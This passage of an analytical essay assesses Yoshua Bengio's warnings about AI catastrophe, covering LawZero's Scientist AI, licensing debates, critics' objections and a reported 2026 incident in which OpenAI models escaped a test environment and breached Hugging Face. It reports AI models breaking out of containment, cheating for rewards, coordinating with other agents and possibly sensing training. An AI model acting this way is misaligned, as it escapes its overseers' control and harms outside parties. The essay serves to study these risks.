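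The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many false safety judgments that fit together, and random errors rarely do. The argument for a small *C* is that nothing in the training rewards danger. Neither argument is a measurement, and the second is weaker. To predict how schemers behave, a system may need to become good at working out schemes, and nobody has shown that training can teach this skill without ever giving the system a goal to use it for. The paper treats this as a possibility that its assumptions have to limit. It also gives requirements for the software that rewrites the training data, but no finished algorithm.

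LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a formal case for the result, based on assumptions that it promises to test with experiments. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that use the Predictor as a component, or interactions between several Predictors. A network of laboratories with defensive AIs would probably involve such interactions.

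There is little experimental evidence about Scientist AI. LawZero's research page includes an experiment with ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed, and the models often answered with perfect accuracy. Since engineers use similar disturbances in training, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to want a different design, but the experiment does not test Scientist AI. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) provides a closer test, using other guardrails that predict the results of an agent's actions. These gave useful protection in some settings, but the benefit varied between models and environments, the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and the guardrails required substantially more computation. Scientist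 AI might do better. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### How much of the plan exists

LawZero started with US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero would open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with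 two data-centre companies.

LawZero matches the 2023 plan in several ways. It is a nonprofit with no investors demanding growth, it works on protection against dangerous AI, and it will probably get most of its money from two democratic governments if they pay the full amount. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, co-president Sam Ramadori said that if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product, "we'll still be opening champagne bottles".

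LawZero is less independent than the essay proposed. It accepted donated computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July (LawZero, 2026), and one of its executives hopes to work with AI companies such as Cohere. A donor has less power over a laboratory than a shareholder does, but a laboratory that needs the donation still has a reason to please the donor. As for governments, Canada's AI minister welcomed the funding as a way to strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and to build AI "on Canadian terms". Bengio hoped to keep the work free of national interests of this kind, although wanting to depend less on foreign technology is different from seeking dominance.

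The largest difference from the essay's proposal is that LawZero is one organisation. Even with a second office, it has no second laboratory with its own leadership and system that could resist if the first one failed. It therefore lacks protection against a single point of failure, and an umbrella body would have nothing to coordinate. LawZero also publishes its central ideas, whereas the essay called for confidentiality. Publishing them lets both critics and attackers examine the safety case.

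The proposed defence has also changed. In 2023 Bengio wanted machines that could fight a rogue AI after somebody else had released it. He now proposes a guardrail, which works only if an agent's operator installs it. It can stop a careless company's agent from doing harm, but not a terrorist's system or one that has already escaped. In slides for a 2025 talk, Bengio called LawZero "my project" and added that "many other endeavours are needed".

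### Licences

Bengio warns in the essay that if licensing requirements and limits on open-source release leave only a few laboratories in charge of the most dangerous systems, the people who control those laboratories may become too powerful. Three years later he asked for licences himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given on 23 September 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents, he said that frontier AI "should be licensed like other critical technologies", such as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and carry liability insurance.

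His statements from 2023 show that this was not a reversal. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the July hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development, and Bengio then asked governments to limit who has access to powerful systems. In his written testimony that day, Bengio proposed a ban on powerful systems that are "not convincingly safe". In December, about three months after the essay appeared, he wanted what was effectively a licensing system, in which developers would have to prove that their systems were safe to obtain authorisation, as drug companies do. He also wanted the regulator to have an off-switch and to decide whether a company could release a powerful model as open source.

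In the essay, Bengio worried about who would hold the licences, so he proposed putting frontier work in nonprofit laboratories under multilateral control. He repeated this proposal in the December statement. Since then he has put more weight on agreements among all countries. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he named three dangers: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. He argued that the world should manage advanced AI as a global public good, run for everyone's benefit rather than for that of a single country or company.

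In the Security Council speech, he again listed concentration of power among the threats, and he called for a global dialogue, shared reporting of incidents and international agreements on safe design. He did not mention public laboratories. Without them, the first licences would probably go to the companies that already lead. Compulsory insurance could add to their advantage, because a large company can pay premiums that would ruin a small one. Insurance would reward safer developers if insurers could identify them, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters Bengio describes, which include human extinction.

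## How was his warning received, and how have the objections held up?

The best-known objections to Bengio's warning respond to the open letters he signed in the spring of 2023 or the posts on his website, rather than to *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, and some appeared before it. They may therefore not apply to everything in the essay. An objection to calling the risk of extinction a global priority, for example, may not affect the essay's case for public laboratories. Some people who work on democracy took an interest in the essay. Democracy Digest's *How democracy can defend humanity against AI’s catastrophic outcomes* summarised its argument without criticising it, and a podcast invited Bengio to talk about how to govern AI.

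Researchers already working on AI safety welcomed his warning. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, described his May 2023 post on rogue AIs favourably in its newsletter. That October, according to Obsolete, he and Hinton were first authors on a position paper warning of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined them. Bengio later presented his alternative design in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk hosted by the safety organisation FAR.AI. This welcome is weak evidence that he was right, since many of these researchers held the view before he did.

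### Objections from his own institute

In July 2023 the magazine *Noema* published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a long reply to the extinction statement. It never mentions Bengio, but three of its four writers, Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, work at Mila, the institute he founded. The fourth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google. The four grant that a rogue superintelligence could cause human extinction, but think this too unlikely to belong beside pandemics and nuclear war on a list of global priorities.

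Richards and colleagues also use biology to dispute the argument, sometimes made, that a superintelligent AI would wipe us out because more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. They answer that intelligence does not decide such cases. In the Late Devonian, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which scientists believe helped cause a mass extinction of species that were often more intelligent than plants. The example weakens the argument, but Bengio does not rely on it. He points out in his FAQ that even a virus could destroy humanity. The example also offers little reassurance about AI, because the plants did their damage without hostility.

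The stronger point is that AI depends on people to mine metals, build chip factories and run power stations. A superintelligent AI would presumably know this and want to preserve people, much as people want to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It could do without people only once machines ran the whole supply chain, from mine to data centre. Richards and colleagues expect that to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software.

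Bengio and his co-authors later accepted much of this objection. Their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents describes an AI that cooperates with people while it is weaker than they are. The remaining disagreement is about how long the AI would depend on people and what that dependence would protect. An AI that needs chip factories needs the people who work in them, who are far fewer than eight billion, and it does not need those workers to be free. This is a serious gap in the reassurance, because Bengio's essay is concerned with democracy as well as survival.

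Richards and colleagues also consider an AI that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They suggest teaching the public about AI and developing software against manipulation, as companies already do against phishing. These measures would help people who do not want to be fooled, but they would do less about the case Bengio raises, in which organised criminals do well-paid jobs without knowing, or presumably much caring, that the client is an AI.

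Richards and colleagues infer from this dependence that people would have checkpoints at which to intervene. Nobody can automate the world's mines and factories overnight or in secret, so each large step would be one such chance. Giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another, and they say people should sound the alarm about this whether or not the AI is superintelligent. Their argument requires people to see the danger coming and then act, and the article gives much better reasons to expect the first than the second.

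### Finite attention

Governments and researchers can take on only so many problems, so Richards and colleagues fear that talk of extinction will draw effort away from tackling surveillance, biased decisions, lost jobs and fraud. In an interview that September, Richards predicted that a politician who heard a long list of AI risks would remember extinction and forget that a biased model should not be deciding mortgages. He said he would have supported the statement if it had merely asked researchers to consider extinction.

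Bengio replies that there is no need to choose. He wants a single regulatory framework for all the harms of AI, with human rights at its centre, and he notes that audits, licences and reporting requirements are useful for any dangerous technology. He and the three Mila researchers agree on several policies. In the interview, the researchers also supported audits, along with AI systems whose workings people can interpret and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety quotes Bengio as wanting such weapons "absolutely to be banned".

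They conflict over other measures. Limits on publishing powerful models make sense if you fear an AI escaping human control, but Richards and colleagues warn that such limits may hinder transparency and protect monopolies. Bengio's essay expresses nearly the same worry about licences. Neither side measured the effect on attention. A frightening risk could plausibly draw attention away from a dull one, but it could also plausibly get politicians interested in AI for the first time.

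Sridhar complained in the interview that people who argue for the risk sometimes start with an AI that has its own goals and then switch, when challenged, to a person using a powerful AI. Although the complaint was not about Bengio's essay, it fits rather well. Bengio's term "rogue AI" openly covers both cases, but the evidence for them differs. Terrorists clearly exist, but showing that one could misuse an AI does not show that an AI would turn on people by itself.

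### Pascal's wager

Richards and colleagues say the case for making extinction a priority uses the same trick as Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, reasoned that a sensible person should believe because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Likewise, if extinction is an infinite loss, multiplying it by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so extinction outweighs every other problem.

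The essay is open to this objection. Bengio writes that even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, which makes the size of the probability irrelevant. His FAQ makes a more defensible argument, that a small probability deserves attention when the possible harm is very large, and this argument does depend on how small the probability is.

Suppose some restrictions on AI would halve the risk of extinction but would also delay medical discoveries that could have saved 100,000 lives. The world has about 8 billion people. If the risk is one in a million, halving it saves 4,000 lives on average, far fewer than the 100,000 lost to the delay. If the risk is 4%, halving it saves 160 million lives on average, which makes the loss look small. The lives saved and lost are equal when the risk is about one in 40,000.

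Even if the probability were one in a million, someone could defend the restrictions by counting future generations. With ten trillion people yet to be born, the restrictions would save about 5 million lives in expectation. This reasoning does start to resemble Pascal's, because a large enough imagined future can outweigh any present sacrifice. If the probability is 4%, counting only people alive today is enough to justify the restrictions. Bengio had distanced himself from long-termism, so his case depends on the probability not being tiny.

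Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, rejects both the comparison with Pascal's wager and the charge of distraction. AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* rightly argues that if a critic has a good reason to think catastrophe is extremely improbable, the debate should be about that reason, and bringing up the wager adds nothing.

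The poll in Bengio's FAQ shows roughly how good the reason would have to be. If there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI becomes affordable within ten years, and a 60% chance that somebody then misuses it or loses control of it, existing defences would have to fail no more than once in 300,000 such cases to bring the total risk down to one in a million. A sceptic can lower the other two probabilities instead, but has to be extremely confident about at least one of the three.

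Richards distrusts this way of reasoning. He compared it to asking palaeontologists what colour a dinosaur was. If none of them knows, a poll with confidence intervals only makes their ignorance look scientific. That is a fair warning about surveys such as the 2022 one cited by the Center for AI Safety, in which 36% of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. That figure is the share of researchers who thought such a catastrophe possible, not the probability that it will happen. But if nobody knows how likely extinction is, Richards and his colleagues could not know that it is "extremely unlikely", as they wrote.

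Another weakness of Pascal's argument is more troublesome for Bengio. The forum essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and threaten everyone else with punishment, so the wager gives no reason to join one rather than another. Similarly, high stakes don't help in choosing a policy when nobody is sure which policies reduce the danger. Sridhar made this point about a pause in AI development, on which even safety researchers disagreed. If a well-meant policy raised the risk from 4% to 5%, it would cause 80 million more deaths on average. Setting up defensive laboratories would be such a policy if they accidentally built a rogue AI.

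Physicists had a similar argument in 1939. Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to keep their work on nuclear chain reactions secret in case it led to a bomb. Enrico Fermi thought the possibility remote, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later recalled that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

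In the FAQ, Bengio takes much the same position as Szilard and calls it "agnostic prudence". Societies prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come, and laws take so long to pass that waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. Szilard's story is a favorable example for the cautious side, since people remember him because the chain reaction worked. It is also an awkward one, because his fear of a German bomb led him to help persuade the American government to take up the research, and the United States built the bomb.

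### LeCun and the Munk Debate

Yann LeCun has been Bengio's most prominent opponent since 2023. In his 2024 replies to critics, Bengio calls him a friend and mentions that they had debated many times. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Roughly two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and a slightly smaller majority supported it afterwards. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

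LeCun expects engineers to make AI safe the way they made jet engines safe, by building it and improving it step by step. The sceptic in Bengio's FAQ argues similarly, asking whether anyone could have written air safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio answers that a technology with more than 100 million users is well past that stage. A better answer is that engineers learn about jet engines from crashes. That method may not work for AI, because a failure could leave nobody able to investigate it, and a system could behave differently while being tested.

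The two men also disagree about whether AI should have goals. LeCun favours machines that plan their actions to meet objectives within safety limits, both set by people. Bengio's Scientist AI has no goals of its own. LeCun's approach has an advantage over training a system on human approval, because engineers would write the objectives down instead of hoping that the system learns them. They would still have to write down the right ones, which is the problem Russell illustrated with the coffee robot. Bengio's predictor avoids that problem on its own, but the problem returns as soon as somebody connects the predictor to an agent.

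### Other AIs

Broadly sympathetic readers raised a different objection. When the Center for AI Safety posted its newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote that Bengio's argument seemed to be missing a step. The commenter argued that even if a rogue AI could defeat humanity as it was in 2023, it would actually face people helped by other AIs about as capable as itself. According to the commenter, this was the most common objection among sceptics who accept that human-level AI is possible.

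Another reader replied that progress might be too sudden for the helpers to arrive in time, a fear Bengio shares. The reader added that a safe AI must obey restrictions that a rogue one can ignore, so it is not obvious why the safe one should stay ahead.

Bengio's essay, published a few months later, partly answers the objection, since his network of laboratories is supposed to supply the helpers. The commenter's reassurance then depends on somebody funding and completing that project in time. It also assumes that the other AIs will side with people, which the events of 2026 made harder to take for granted.

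### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company. Booth (2026) recounts in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software, but they broke out of the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited.

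In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) described the year's cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of the loss of control he had been warning about. A week later, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. Richards and colleagues had written in 2023 that most researchers would surely reject nuclear-style control of AI research, and had taken this as a sign that they did not really believe in the danger, but Bengio, at least, had come to accept such control.

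In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, dated 11 September, Bengio attributes this behaviour to how companies train AI models. They first train a model to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn rewards. It may be rewarded for correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools, or for whatever human raters approve of. If cheating earns the reward and nobody notices, training strengthens cheating. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to succeed, including ways their developers did not want, so Bengio expects the incidents to become more severe unless companies change how they train models.

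He applies the same reasoning to groups. Agents with overlapping goals benefit from communicating and working together, and he writes that the agents in the recent incidents did coordinate. This bears directly on the commenter's objection, because a rogue AI surrounded by others with the same kind of training might find them useful.

Bengio says that an AI "seeks" a goal only in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight, and that his argument does not require consciousness. He presents his explanation as a set of hypotheses. It fits the incidents, but he wrote it after they happened, so it still needs to be tested by seeing whether systems trained differently behave better.

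Sceptics objected to the word "rogue". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said the agent had done what it was asked to do: "Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Higgins also argues that journalists had accepted without question the industry's story about how powerful its products are.

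Woodward's description is close to what Bengio means by misalignment. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why getting out was a good way to do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives an explanation much like Bengio's. The company at first treated the breach mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

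Higgins is right that AI companies can profit from making their products sound powerful. Bengio addressed the suspicion of a "marketing stunt" before the UN Security Council that September, saying that he understood the distrust but that many independent experts had validated the behaviour. The details that emerged later also seem unlikely to have been advertising, since they suggested that OpenAI had ignored warnings.

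### What happened at the checkpoints

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was monitoring the tests adequately. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time.

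The company carried on even though people saw the problem at a checkpoint. Richards and colleagues were thinking of far larger and more public steps, such as automating mining and shipping, and one company's failure does not prove that whole societies would ignore those. But it does count against the assumption that people will act on a warning when a competitor is close behind.

Richards's forecast has only partly held up. In the 2023 interview he expected AI to arrive first as a collection of services, each doing a limited job, and agents to come later. Chatbots did come before capable agents, but agents that could break into a company followed less than three years after he spoke, which left little time to learn from the services.

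The breach at Hugging Face also bears on the argument that talk of rogue AI might draw attention away from present concerns. Richards and colleagues had listed cybersecurity among those concerns, but the cybersecurity problem there was an AI that had escaped its developer's control. Better monitoring of the tests would have helped with both cybersecurity and rogue AI.

All this should change someone's estimate of extinction risk more if the breach would be surprising in a world where the danger is small. If such a breach is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, somebody who began at 4% should move to about 11%, while somebody who began at one in a million should move to about three in a million and can remain a sceptic. Richards and colleagues might not accept the factor of three, because they had said all along that flawed AI systems could cause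 serious accidents.

The breach is good evidence for the early part of Bengio's argument. In 2023 he could only ask whether a superhuman AI with internet access might break into other computers. Three years later, models attacked Hugging Face in pursuit of a test result, though nobody had told them to attack it. The later steps, in which an AI resists being switched off, learns to manage without human labour and turns against people, are still predictions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face still depended on people to make their chips and keep their data centres supplied with power.
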